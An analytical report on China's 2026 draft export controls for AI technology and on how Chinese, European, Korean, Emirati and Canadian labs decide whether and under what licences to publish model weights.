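The ministry began asking for information before the catalogue was final. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or pass control of it to a foreign owner. They must decide for themselves whether the requirement applies, and it also covers deals they had started but not finished. On the form, they give the recipient, the country, the purpose and the expected value. These questions suit a sale much better than the publication of a file that anybody may download.

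DeepSeek and MiniMax were the first labs publicly known to have registered. Within a week of the announcement, *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, reported that both had registered and then published and licensed technology abroad. It did not name the models. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quoted an English version in which the companies "obtained" the rights to do so, which makes registration sound like approval. The Chinese text mentions only a registration, and the ministry's announcement doesn't require companies to wait for permission. The report is weak evidence of how the system will treat labs, since it comes from state media and neither company immediately commented.

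Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in July, before any of this began. Its next flagship will be a better test of the rules' effect, but even on the company's usual six-month schedule it would not arrive until about January 2027. If it is as large as K3, the draft would require Moonshot to have at least an automatic licence to publish it.

The new catalogue may be in force by then. Public comments closed on 15 November, and a Reuters source cited in EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft* (2026) expected that the government could finish before 2027 and publish guidance afterwards. The previous full revision took about a year, from a draft in late 2022 to a final version in December 2023, and the law firm Han Kun found that the ministry had narrowed several frontier-technology entries after companies commented. This time, companies had a say earlier.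 Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that the AI entries had already changed since a draft some months before, and that they now mostly wanted clearer instructions for applying them.

### Is Beijing answering Washington?

The spokesperson called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country. Chinese commentators discuss the rivalry with the United States more openly. Nanfengchuang describes the list as a bargaining chip in international talks on AI, and Yuyuan Tantian contrasts it with American rules that sort foreign buyers by country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, also places it in the context of competition with Washington.

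The AI entries are unlikely to be simple retaliation against the United States. Officials began work on them in the first half of 2026, before the American accusations against Moonshot in July and the November rule on rented chips. American chip controls are much older and may well have influenced the entries. But the draft also controls solar technology, which has little to do with American policy on language models, and a government that wanted to hurt American users would probably not have made publication the easy route.

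A takeover attempt probably had more influence on the details. Manus, a start-up that built a popular AI agent in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed that December to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. China's planning agency ordered the parties to undo the deal in April 2026, and Manus confirmed in August that the deal was over. Nanfengchuang credits the case with pushing the new controls forward, and the registration rule covers this kind of deal, including a change of control to a foreign owner. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) gave a similar reason, that China used to import most of its advanced technology and now has more of its own to lose.

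Beijing seems mainly to be pursuing its own aims, with any bargaining value secondary. Its claim to treat all countries alike is only partly true, because the ministry promises easier terms for technology shared among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. That fits a policy of using models to build goodwill in developing countries while keeping control over private sales.

### A lab under both governments

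China's draft export rules exempt APIs and put their strictest requirement on private transfers of weights. American officials, by contrast, worry most about services that Chinese companies run themselves, since these can send users' data to China, and American law allows people to download the weights. A Z.ai product director told an interviewer that the company had to publish its weights to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API".

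The two policies can push a lab towards publication. The invented lab whose own service a foreign government has banned earned 50 by keeping its weights private and 54 by publishing them. If it could also license the private weights to a single American cloud company for 12, it would earn 62 and would not publish. Under the Chinese draft, that contract needs an ordinary licence. If the ministry refused one, publishing at 54 would again be the lab's best choice, and developers in third countries would get the weights.

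If Washington also barred American companies from hosting the model, the lab would keep its weights private and sell access elsewhere, which the Chinese draft does not restrict.

Selling access takes chips, though, and American policy makes the Chinese exemption less useful. Beijing offers easy terms to a lab that runs a model on its own cloud abroad, but the American rule of November limits the chips the lab can rent there. Moonshot gave up a $150 million lease on Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to Huxiu, and had earlier stopped taking new subscribers after Kimi K3's release because it was short of computing power. Chinese data centres are also busy, and serving the more than 200 million daily users of ByteDance's Doubao takes chips away from training.

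Labs can't be sure that the licence will stay automatic. The ministry could begin to review applications properly if an open model were used in a serious cyberattack on China, and the registrations already give it advance notice of what some labs plan to publish. The draft exempts anything already public, so a lab with a finished model has a reason to publish before the rules tighten, but the threat of an American ban on hosting gives it a reason to wait.

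## Have foreign restrictions made Chinese labs publish more or less?

Chinese labs publish far more of their best models than they did in 2024, even though the United States has tightened its restrictions on them since then. The restrictions probably caused little of the increase. A rival's release or a lab's need for money usually explains the timing of a decision better than government action does.

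### The release record

The table lists the main language models of eight labs alongside the main American and Chinese measures. "At launch" means the lab published the weights within about a day of releasing the model. Many of the 2026 dates come from Willison (2026), a programmer whose blog covers new models, and from Forkast (2026).

| Date | Model or measure | Weights and licence |
|---|---|---|
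| 2024 | Flagships of Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax, Baidu and ByteDance | Private |
| Sep 2024 | Alibaba Qwen2.5-72B | At launch, with limits on use |
| Nov 2024 | Tencent Hunyuan-Large | At launch, excluding the EU |
| Dec 2024 | DeepSeek V3 | At launch, with limits on large commercial use |
| Jan 2025 | MiniMax-01 | At launch, MiniMax's own terms |
| 16 Jan 2025 | *Z.ai goes on the Entity List* | *US measure* |
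| 20 Jan 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | At launch, MIT |
| Apr 2025 | *Nvidia's H20 chip needs an export licence* | *US measure* |
| Apr 2025 | Alibaba Qwen3 | At launch, Apache 2.0 |
| Jun 2025 | Baidu ERNIE 4.5 | About 15 weeks after launch, Apache 2.0 |
| Jul 2025 | Moonshot Kimi K2 | At launch, MIT with a naming condition |
| Jul 2025 | Z.ai GLM-4.5 | At launch, MIT |
| Sep 2025 | Alibaba Qwen3-Max | Private |
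| Oct 2025 | MiniMax M2 | At launch, MIT |
| Nov 2025 | Baidu ERNIE 5.0 | Private |
| Dec 2025 | *Pentagon must remove DeepSeek* | *US measure* |
| Feb 2026 | Z.ai GLM-5 | At launch, MIT |
| Feb 2026 | Alibaba Qwen3.5 (397 billion parameters) | At launch, Apache 2.0 |
| Mar 2026 | MiniMax M2.7 | About a month after launch |
| Apr 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | At launch, MIT |
| May 2026 | Alibaba Qwen3.7-Max | Private |
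| 12 Jun 2026 | *Anthropic's top models need an export licence* | *US measure* |
| Jun 2026 | MiniMax M3 | 11 days after launch, fee terms for large companies |
| Jun 2026 | Z.ai GLM-5.2 | 3 days after launch, MIT |
| Jul 2026 | Tencent Hy3 | At launch, Apache 2.0 |
| Jul 2026 | Moonshot Kimi K3 | 11 days after launch, fee terms for large hosts |
| Aug 2026 | Alibaba Qwen3.8-Max | 9 days after launch, fee terms for large hosts |
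| 16 Oct 2026 | *Draft export licences for the largest models* | *Chinese measure* |
| Oct 2026 | Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro | Promised 12 days after launch |
| 19 Nov 2026 | *Limits on chips that Chinese firms rent abroad* | *US measure* |
| Nov 2026 | Tencent Hy4 | Apache 2.0, after an open preview in August |
| Nov 2026 | Z.ai GLM-5.4 | Promised, no date |
| 2024 to 2026 | ByteDance's Doubao flagships | Private |

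Five of the eight labs kept their flagships private in 2024. By the end of 2026, only ByteDance had never published a flagship, although it has published smaller models.

The labs have also become slower to publish. In 2025 most posted the weights at launch, but in 2026 several sold access to the model for a few days first. Z.ai, for example, gave subscribers to its coding service access to GLM-5.2 on 13 June and posted the weights on 16 June. The delay lets a lab sign up customers while the model is in the news and before cheaper hosts offer it, though a few days of exclusive sales can't bring in much money.

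Z.ai, by contrast, gave no date for publishing the weights of GLM-5.4, saying on release only that it would do so "after completing necessary safety hardening". Two months earlier, Anthropic had warned about the hacking ability of Z.ai's previous flagship, GLM-5.3. That model fully succeeded in 4% of its attempts to take control of vulnerable programs, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview and none for GLM-5.2. Z.ai may be responding to that warning or to the Chinese draft rules, or it may want to remain the model's only seller for longer. If the warning was the reason, American criticism has delayed the release, even though no American law could stop it.

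### A record with no comparison group

All eight labs in the table have worked under American chip controls since October 2022, operate under the same Chinese government and compete with one another. No Chinese lab was exempt from the controls, so we can't observe how much one would have published without them. The table also omits models that labs never trained because they lacked chips, and models that their lawyers persuaded them not to release.

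DeepSeek is a useful test of whether American bans make labs publish less, because Congress singled it out by name. It published V3.2 under the MIT licence on 1 December 2025, a few weeks before the Pentagon ban became law, and V4 on the same terms four months after the ban. A list of new open models by Lambert and Brand (2026) also includes a DeepSeek model dated 17 October, the day after the Chinese draft and three days before the Department of Homeland Security published its own ban. None of these measures visibly changed what DeepSeek did. But DeepSeek lost hardly any business to the bans, so we can infer little from this about how a lab would respond to losing Amazon.

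Some Chinese commentators argue that chip controls made labs publish more. In *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026), the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua says the controls pushed Chinese companies away from the American approach of building closed systems with enormous computing power. Fortune (2026) argues more broadly that scarce capital, limited computing power and small profits at home all lead companies to open release and foreign markets.

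The timing fits Ma's argument poorly, since five of the eight labs still kept their flagship models private two years after the controls began. Fortune's version fits ByteDance, which is rich and closed, but not Tencent, which is also rich and has moved to the most permissive licences.

The chip controls may have indirectly encouraged labs to publish, through their effect on DeepSeek. Scarce chips gave DeepSeek a strong reason to train efficiently, and R1 drew so much attention partly because it seemed cheap. If R1 persuaded other labs to publish, as some of them say, the controls contributed to their decisions. Nobody can measure that contribution, and DeepSeek might have valued efficiency anyway.

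### Z.ai between the Entity List and R1

The United States put Z.ai on the Entity List, and Z.ai then published the weights of its flagship model. The Federal Register (2025) published the listing on 16 January 2025, four days before DeepSeek released R1, so either event could have led Z.ai to publish the weights.

Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, had published models before the listing, including GLM-130B in 2022, as it said in its statement on the listing (translated by Geopolitechs). By 2024 it kept its flagship private and published smaller models under a restrictive licence of its own. In March 2025 it said it would release several open-source models that year, according to Caixin's *Zhipu AI Raises 1 Billion Yuan* (2025). In April it released a family of mid-sized models, its first under the MIT licence. It released its new flagship, GLM-4.5, under the same licence on 28 July (Willison, 2025).

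The listing gave Z.ai no direct reason to publish its model weights, because Americans could still legally buy access to its models. Z.ai said at the time that it expected little effect on its business, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*, though a company would have reason to say that in any case.

Zixuan Li, Z.ai's product director, said in a podcast interview recorded in October 2025, The Cognitive Revolution's *China's AI Upstarts*, that when R1 came out, the company realised it could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from its API. He didn't mention the Entity List as a reason. Z.ai was preparing to sell shares to the public, so he may not have wanted to dwell on American sanctions. But Pandaily's *Zhipu AI Secures Strategic Financing from Hangzhou State-Owned Investors*, from around March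 2025, had already linked the turn to open models with DeepSeek's rise.

Other labs provide the best evidence on whether the Entity List explains Z.ai's change in publishing. Baidu published ERNIE 4.5 in June 2025 and Moonshot published its first open flagship in July, and neither was on the list. Baidu's change was more surprising, because its chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax as adjusting within months of R1. MiniMax is a weaker example, since it had published MiniMax-01 a few days before R1. But if unlisted labs made the same change in the same months, the listing isn't needed to explain Z.ai's change.

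R1 also threatened Z.ai's sales inside China. At the time, Z.ai earned most of its money by installing models on customers' own machines. Li said that these customers now asked for DeepSeek, which any contractor could install. It had become hard to sell a flagship model with private weights to a Chinese bank that could get R1 free. Li also said that Chinese companies and media watch which Chinese models Americans praise, so a good reputation in the US helps Z.ai sell in China.

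American distrust of a Chinese lab's API, which Li also gave as a reason, would have existed without the Entity List, because unlisted Chinese labs face it too. Not all Americans shared that distrust. Li said in the same interview that Americans provided about half of Z.ai's overseas revenue, although its overseas service ran from Singapore. Many of those customers were presumably individual programmers with no compliance department to stop them.

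In June 2026 Z.ai linked a release to American policy. It launched GLM-5.2 the day after a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off its two strongest models. Z.ai's announcement, reproduced in *GLM 5.2 Is Out* (2026), called the "sudden restriction of certain frontier models" regrettable and said that the path to artificial general intelligence "must never be enclosed by high walls". But Z.ai had already been publishing its flagship models for almost a year, and it couldn't have trained a new one in a day. The order gave it good publicity and perhaps a reason to release the model sooner. Its shares rose 32.8% on the next trading day, Chang reported in the South China Morning Post.

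### The weights that labs held back in spring 2026

Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reviewed ten main open-weight releases from January and February 2026, eight of which were Chinese. Then several Chinese labs seemed to stop publishing weights. When MiniMax launched M2.7 on 18 March without its weights, CIW's *MiniMax closes its weights as China's open-source era fades* (2026) asked whether the period of openness was ending. AI Productivity's *Chinese AI Labs Are All Withholding Open-Source Models at the Same Time* (2026) listed six models that labs had announced but not published, and suggested Chinese regulation as one possible cause.

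The claim of a general retreat was out of date within weeks. Z.ai published GLM-5.1 under the MIT licence on 7 April. MiniMax published M2.7 later that month, and Alibaba released a Qwen3.6 model with 27 billion parameters on 22 April. By mid-May, *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reported that all the leading open labs had released new models in the previous month.

Chinese labs did keep some models for their own services, including Z.ai's GLM-5-Turbo and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributes this to the labs' need to make money. Z.ai had revenue of 724 million yuan in 2025 and an adjusted net loss of 3.18 billion yuan, according to Caixin (2026). Z.ai and MiniMax had also listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so they now had public shareholders to answer to.

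Foreign restrictions do not explain this episode well. The United States had loosened its rule on Nvidia's H200 chip in January and introduced no major new measure against the labs between then and April. The stock market did not clearly push the labs toward publishing or withholding weights either. MiniMax's shares had risen about 475% since its listing when it withheld the weights of M2.7. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5, and its shares rose more than 38% on the day in February when it revealed that it had made the model, which had impressed developers while it was anonymous. Investors seem to have rewarded strong models whether or not the labs published the weights.

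Z.ai and MiniMax have published most of their models and still raised their API prices, which Caixin attributes to strong demand and a shortage of computing power. The main objection to Kyle Chan's argument that scarce chips favour publication is that cheaper hosts would force a lab to cut its prices. The price rises weaken that objection, at least for periods when every host is busy.

### Alibaba's changes of mind

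Alibaba has switched between open and private flagships more often than any other lab. It published Qwen3 in April 2025 and kept Qwen3-Max private that September. The dispute between its engineers and managers over publishing reached the Chinese press in January 2026. Cheung and Wang add that it may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, then chief technology officer of the cloud division.

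Alibaba's open and private models sometimes differ little. In February the company published the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and sold a private model called Qwen3.5-Plus beside it. Junyang Lin, an Alibaba researcher, explained that Plus was a hosted version of the same model. It added search and a tool for running code, and could take in about four times as much text at once, so customers who chose it were paying for Alibaba's service more than for unpublished weights.

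Alibaba's "Max" models were different because customers couldn't get an equivalent anywhere else. Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen3.7-Max private in May 2026. Two months later it announced that it would publish those of Qwen3.8-Max, its strongest model yet, with 2.4 trillion parameters.

Two events in mid-July could explain Alibaba's reversal. On 16 July Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish the weights, which meant a rival would soon be giving away a model of similar size to Alibaba's. On 17 July Xi Jinping called for open source in a speech in Shanghai. Willison reports a theory from the technology analyst Ben Thompson that the speech influenced Alibaba. It may have, since Alibaba's announcement came within days, but companies rarely take only a weekend to decide on a flagship release. The speech can't explain Moonshot's decision, because Moonshot made its promise the day before.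 ByteDance kept its models private even after the speech.

Alibaba also found a compromise between its engineers and its managers. It published Qwen3.8-Max on 12 August with its condition for large hosts, and released the smaller Qwen3.8-27B the same week without that condition. On an index that combines many tests, the smaller model scored one point below GLM-5.2, which is almost thirty times its size. A company can therefore get a very good Qwen model free without negotiating with Alibaba. AI Proem's *Inside China's AI Monetization Engine* had already described Alibaba's mixture of private and open models as a hybrid strategy, and the new licence adds a third kind of model, published with a condition for large hosts.

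### Kimi K3 and the return of conditions

Moonshot's licences show the same change more gradually. Its first open flagship, Kimi K2, used the MIT licence with an added requirement that any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the name "Kimi K2". Under K3's licence, a company that sells access to models must sign an agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates took in more than $20 million over twelve months. Willison notes that Moonshot no longer describes the licence as a modified MIT licence and consistently calls K3 "open weight" rather than open source.

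Whether Chinese labs publish more or less depends partly on what counts as publishing. Anyone can now download more of their flagship models than in 2024 or 2025. But licence terms for flagships were loosest in 2025, and Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba have since tightened theirs. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Tencent still use standard open licences.

*免费的代价* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site TMTPost, attributes the difference between Z.ai and Moonshot to how they earn money. In this account, Z.ai wants GLM to spread as widely as possible and bring developers back to its own platform, because it made 86.5% of its revenue from its API and related services in the first half of 2026, while Moonshot depends more on other hosts and so has to charge them. This explanation is too simple, because Moonshot's API also brought in more than 70% of its revenue, according to the same article. Z.ai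 also lost most of GLM-5.3-Flash's traffic on OpenRouter to other hosts within three weeks.

A shortage of chips may better explain Moonshot's licence terms. After K3's launch, Moonshot lacked the computing power to keep taking new subscribers, and if it can't serve the demand itself, fees from companies that can are worth more to it. If so, American chip controls helped make the licence stricter without weakening Moonshot's reasons to publish.

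The conditions didn't deter hosts. On the day Moonshot published the weights, OpenRouter listed seven companies offering K3, and most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. By September more than ten outside hosts offered it, including the American companies Together AI and Fireworks. The matching prices may be due to influence the licence gives Moonshot, or only to the expense of running so large a model.

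Kimi K3.1 Pro, an upgrade that Moonshot launched on 23 October, is the first flagship a leading lab has released since the Chinese draft rules. Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 4 November. "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) ranked it the best model with downloadable weights on 3 December. So neither the draft rules nor the American accusations against Moonshot in July stopped the company from publishing its strongest model.

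### What labs gain by publishing

Restrictions can only discourage labs from publishing if they take away something the labs gain by it. Downloads are the most quoted measure of that gain. Meinhardt and colleagues give Chinese developers 17.1% of all downloads from Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, against 15.8% for American ones. Xinhua gives Chinese models 41% for the year to July 2026. Some of that increase may come from how the downloads were counted. In the first count, about two-thirds of downloads went to developers elsewhere or to ones with no clear nationality. Xinhua doesn't explain how its count treats that group, and leaving it out would raise the Chinese share a great deal.

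Both figures count downloads rather than users. A company that fetches a model again each time it starts a server can add thousands to the total, while one that copies the files internally adds one. Small models also get far more downloads than large ones, because more people can run them. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#19)*, therefore introduced a measure that compares each model's downloads with those of other models of similar size. Derivative models are harder to produce by accident than downloads, and Meinhardt and colleagues found that 63% of the new derivatives on Hugging Face in September 2025 were built on Chinese models.

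OpenRouter's figures measure actual use, but low prices inflate them. TMTPost reports that Chinese models handled more than 60% of the platform's tokens by the middle of 2026. Some of that traffic was free. Tencent offered Hy3 there for free for two weeks in July, and Z.ai offered GLM-5.3-Flash free and anonymously as Ox Alpha for six days in August. Ox Alpha topped the daily ranking on its first day and served more than 500,000 people, and Z.ai paid for all the computing.

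American businesses use Chinese models much less than those rankings suggest. Few businesses in the Ramp data pay a platform that serves open models, and those platforms also sell American and European models. The data miss companies that run the weights on their own machines and those that use Chinese models without realising it. Some of the most valuable use is hidden in this way. For example, Moonshot confirmed that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 for its Composer 2 model through Fireworks, under an authorised commercial partnership, but a count of Chinese model users would have missed Cursor's customers.

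Publishing has at least not prevented fast growth in revenue. Moonshot's annualised revenue passed $100 million in March 2026 and $300 million in mid-June, before it released K3 under a stricter licence. Z.ai's annualised API revenue was about $1.6 billion at the end of August, up 60% from early July, although anyone could download its models. Demand for AI was rising everywhere, so the labs might have earned as much or more by keeping their models private. In AI Proem's *Z.ai/ Zhipu*, Li said that publishing makes it hard to earn revenue because a lab then has to compete with other hosts on speed and stability, but he thought the fame was worth it.

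That fame can also bring in customers whom American restrictions barely affect. In September HUMAIN, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, released an Arabic model that it had commissioned from MiniMax, which trained M3 further on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic text. M3's weights were already public, so HUMAIN could have hired someone else, but it paid the lab that knew the model best. If the United States barred its own companies from hosting M3, MiniMax could still sell that kind of work in Saudi Arabia.

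## How have labs outside the United States and China responded?

All the leading Chinese labs have faced the same American restrictions, so their releases alone can't show how much those restrictions mattered. Labs in Europe, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Canada offer a comparison, because American officials are far less suspicious of them. Most of these labs publish weights too, and some attach conditions much like Moonshot's. The comparison is rough because they differ from Chinese labs in other ways, above all in who funds them.

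| Developer | Model | Terms for the weights | Tie to a large market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (France) | Large 4, October 2026 | Sellers of hosted access need a separate licence | Sells at home in the EU; uses Nvidia chips |
| Swiss public universities | Apertus, September 2025 | Apache 2.0 | Users in the neighbouring EU |
| SK Telecom (South Korea) | A.X K2, July 2026 | Apache 2.0 | Nvidia chips |
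| LG AI Research (South Korea) | K-EXAONE 2.0, July 2026 | Apache 2.0 | Nvidia chips |
| Upstage (South Korea) | Solar Open 2, July 2026 | Commercial use allowed, with a naming condition | Nvidia chips |
| Motif (South Korea) | Motif 3 beta, July 2026 | Non-commercial use only | Nvidia chips |
| Technology Innovation Institute (UAE) | Falcon-H1, May 2025 | Apache-style, with a use policy | American export licences for chips |
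| MBZUAI (UAE) | K2 Think V2, January 2026 | Apache 2.0 | American export licences for chips |
| Cohere (Canada) | Command A, March 2025 | Non-commercial use only | Sells to governments and regulated industries, including in Germany |

### Mistral and its home law

Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 through its API on 6 October 2026, promised the weights by the end of the month, and posted them on 29 October. The 23-day gap was about twice as long as the one Moonshot left for Kimi K3. During that time, three more weeks of training raised the model's score on a test of coding agents from 28% to 41%, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

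Mistral Large 4's licence lets anyone use, change and pass on the weights, but a company that sells hosted access to models needs a separate agreement with Mistral before any commercial use. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Mistral Large 4* that this requirement applies to every such host, whereas Moonshot's condition begins at $20 million in revenue. A bank can run Large 4 for its own staff without such an agreement.

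Mistral's flagship terms, like those of Moonshot and Alibaba, were loosest in 2025 and tighter in 2026. In July 2024 Mistral allowed only research and non-commercial use of its flagship (Willison, *Mistral Large 2*). It released the next one in December 2025 under Apache 2.0 (European Open Source AI Index, *Mistral Large 3*). For another model, it used a *Modified MIT License* (2025) that barred companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Mistral was on no American blacklist and could buy Nvidia's chips, which makes it less likely that American restrictions caused the same change at the Chinese labs.

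EU law gave Mistral a reason to keep the Apache 2.0 licence, since its new licence almost certainly doesn't qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption. Mistral adopted the new licence anyway, less than three months after the Commission gained the power to impose fines. It had already signed the EU's code of practice, so preparing the extra documents required without the exemption probably took little work.

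The exemption may not have been available under any licence. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres. Even if those chips were no faster than an H100 and ran at 40% of their peak speed, they would pass the EU's systemic-risk threshold in about eleven weeks:

> 10^25 ÷ (3,800 × 990 trillion × 0.4) ≈ 6.6 million seconds

Mistral also tried to change the EU's AI Act before it had to comply. In late 2023 it lobbied against binding rules for general-purpose models, and the French government argued its case in Brussels. In July 2025 Mistral's chief executive signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause in the Act, and the company signed the Act's code of practice the same month. Labs based outside the EU can rarely count on a member government to argue for them.

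The Act did not visibly delay the release on safety grounds either. Mistral said it had noticed during the preview that the model could make attacks on other people's systems easier, and that it would strengthen the safeguards over the coming months, but it published the weights anyway. Mistral reports that the released version refuses about 97% of malicious hacking requests, but anyone who runs a copy will get later improvements only by installing a newer version. Z.ai, which is based outside Europe, cited safety work as its reason for holding back GLM-5.4.

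### Apertus, a model made to fit the rules

The Swiss federal universities EPFL and ETH Zurich built Apertus with the national supercomputing centre and published it in September 2025. Switzerland is outside the EU, but the team said it designed the model with the AI Act's transparency duties and Swiss privacy and copyright law in mind. Of the labs in the table, the Apertus team gave the clearest regulatory reason for how it made its model.

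The rules affected the training data most. The team checked which websites had told AI companies' crawlers to stay away, and removed those sites' pages even from archives collected before the owners objected. It published the weights, the code and the method for rebuilding the data set. A related study by some of the same researchers found that leaving out such pages hardly reduced a model's general knowledge but hurt performance in specialised fields such as medicine, where a few publishers hold much of the best text.

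Nobody can recall published weights, so the team also tried another way to handle requests to delete personal data. It can add each request to a filter that blocks the data from the model's answers, and the model's terms advise users to download an updated filter every six months. This depends entirely on users choosing to apply the filter, but it is one of the few attempts to keep meeting a continuing legal duty for weights that other people run.

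The Apertus team had less to lose by complying with the EU's rules than a company would. Public money paid for the work, and the team had no API business for cheaper hosts to undercut. The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Apertus shows that a lab can publish a model of this size and meet the EU's rules, but it is weaker evidence about what a company would do with a model that took three or four times as much computation to train.

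### South Korea's national models

The South Korean government is running a contest to build AI models that don't depend on foreign ones. By 31 July 2026, all four remaining teams had put the weights of their second-round models on Hugging Face (서, 2026, *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교*). SK Telecom used Apache 2.0 from the first round. LG started with its own licence and switched to Apache for K-EXAONE 2.0, the largest of the four models at 750 billion parameters. Upstage allows commercial use but requires anyone who publishes a derivative model to put "Solar" at the front of its name. Motif requires written permission for any commercial use.

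None of the Korean labs excludes a country in its licences, although they are subject to South Korea's AI Basic Act, which some Chinese labs have avoided through licence terms. Korean labs don't need such exclusions, partly because the Act's ordinary duties fall mainly on whoever runs a service. They already run services at home, so publishing the weights adds little to their duties. They are also some way from triggering the extra duties for the largest models. K-EXAONE 2.0, which uses 37 billion parameters per token, would have needed roughly 450 trillion tokens of training text to reach the threshold.

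In January 2026 the science ministry dropped Naver Cloud, one of the country's biggest technology companies, from the contest because its entry used a component with weights from Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen's licence allowed this, and the component would have kept working whatever Beijing or Washington did. The ministry wanted a model that Koreans had trained from scratch, which is a stricter aim than protecting against loss of access.

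On 18 August the ministry dropped Motif as well, despite its strong showing on global benchmarks, Lee (2026) reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*. Motif had the most restrictive licence of the four, but there is too little evidence to conclude that the ministry dropped it for that reason. The scores came from benchmarks, experts and users, and the vice-minister called the differences on all three very small, according to 안 (2026) in *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"(상보)*.

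The government will give the three remaining teams more Nvidia B200 chips and is preparing a new scheme for models of the highest class. It will choose two of the teams as winners early in 2027 (박 (2026), in *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정*). The teams' plans are mostly domestic. SK Telecom wants to build something the whole Korean industry can use, and Upstage plans to spread its model through the web portal Daum and support more Asian languages (안 and 서 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것*). Lower prices from other hosts matter little to a telecoms company that gets its chips from the state.

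### American chips in the Emirates

The United Arab Emirates began publishing models before most Chinese labs began publishing their flagships. Its Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre, released Falcon 40B in May 2023 under terms that required large users to pay 10% of their revenue. Within days it dropped that requirement and moved the model to the Apache 2.0 licence. That September it published the much larger Falcon 180B, under terms that required separate permission to sell hosted access. Chinese labs adopted similar conditions almost three years later.

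The institute trained Falcon 180B on Amazon's cloud, using up to 4,096 Nvidia chips. From November 2023 the United States required a licence to send advanced chips to the Emirates, partly for fear that they would reach China. Emirati labs kept publishing models, including Falcon-H1 in May 2025 and K2 Think that September, but these were smaller, and the biggest Falcon-H1 has 34 billion parameters. Scarcer chips may be part of the reason, although many labs were moving to smaller, more efficient models.

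MBZUAI, a state university for AI, and the Emirati company G42 built K2 Think by further training one of Alibaba's Qwen models. G42 had promised Washington to cut its ties with Chinese equipment suppliers, and it still needed American approval for its chips. Two months after the release, the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips to G42. Basing a published model on Qwen evidently did not prevent G42 from getting the licence. By January 2026, MBZUAI had replaced the Qwen base model with one of its own.

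The chip licences give Washington a lot of control over what Emirati labs can train, but these releases show no sign that it has used that control to influence whether the labs publish model weights.

### Cohere's private copies

Cohere, based in Toronto, sells mainly to governments, banks and other regulated customers. It published the weights of Command A in March 2025 for non-commercial use only, so businesses must pay to use it. Cohere's coding model *North Mini Code* is open source but far smaller, with 30 billion parameters. In July 2026 Cohere signed a letter by Nvidia and others supporting open-weight models (Nichols, 2026, *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*).

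Cohere installs its models privately under contract, so its larger customers can get a copy on their own machines without Cohere publishing the weights. A bank with such a copy has most of the protection against losing a hosted service that an open-weight model would give it. Customers who fear that loss therefore won't necessarily reward labs for publishing. A Chinese lab would find private installation harder to offer, because Beijing's draft rules are stricter on private transfers than on publication.

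Governments are an important part of Cohere's business. The Canadian government is taking a stake of 1.6 billion Canadian dollars in the company, which has promised to stay Canadian (Potter 2026, *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere*). Cohere has also joined with the German company Aleph Alpha and will have headquarters in Berlin and Toronto, which should help it sell to European ministries that want a supplier outside the United States.

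### Did the June interruption raise demand?

In June 2026, an American export order led Anthropic to switch off two of its models for nearly three weeks. At the G7 summit that month, French President Emmanuel Macron warned Donald Trump and several AI executives that being able to "turn off the switch" overnight would hurt the companies as well as their European customers.

Sellers of models that customers can run themselves say that demand has grown. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, said in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) that "business continuity" was the top request from customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare. Cohere (2026) said its latest financing round, which could reach 7 billion Canadian dollars, was a response to "surging" demand for sovereign AI, meaning systems that a country or company controls itself. Both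 companies profit if buyers believe this, and neither statement includes sales figures from before and after June.

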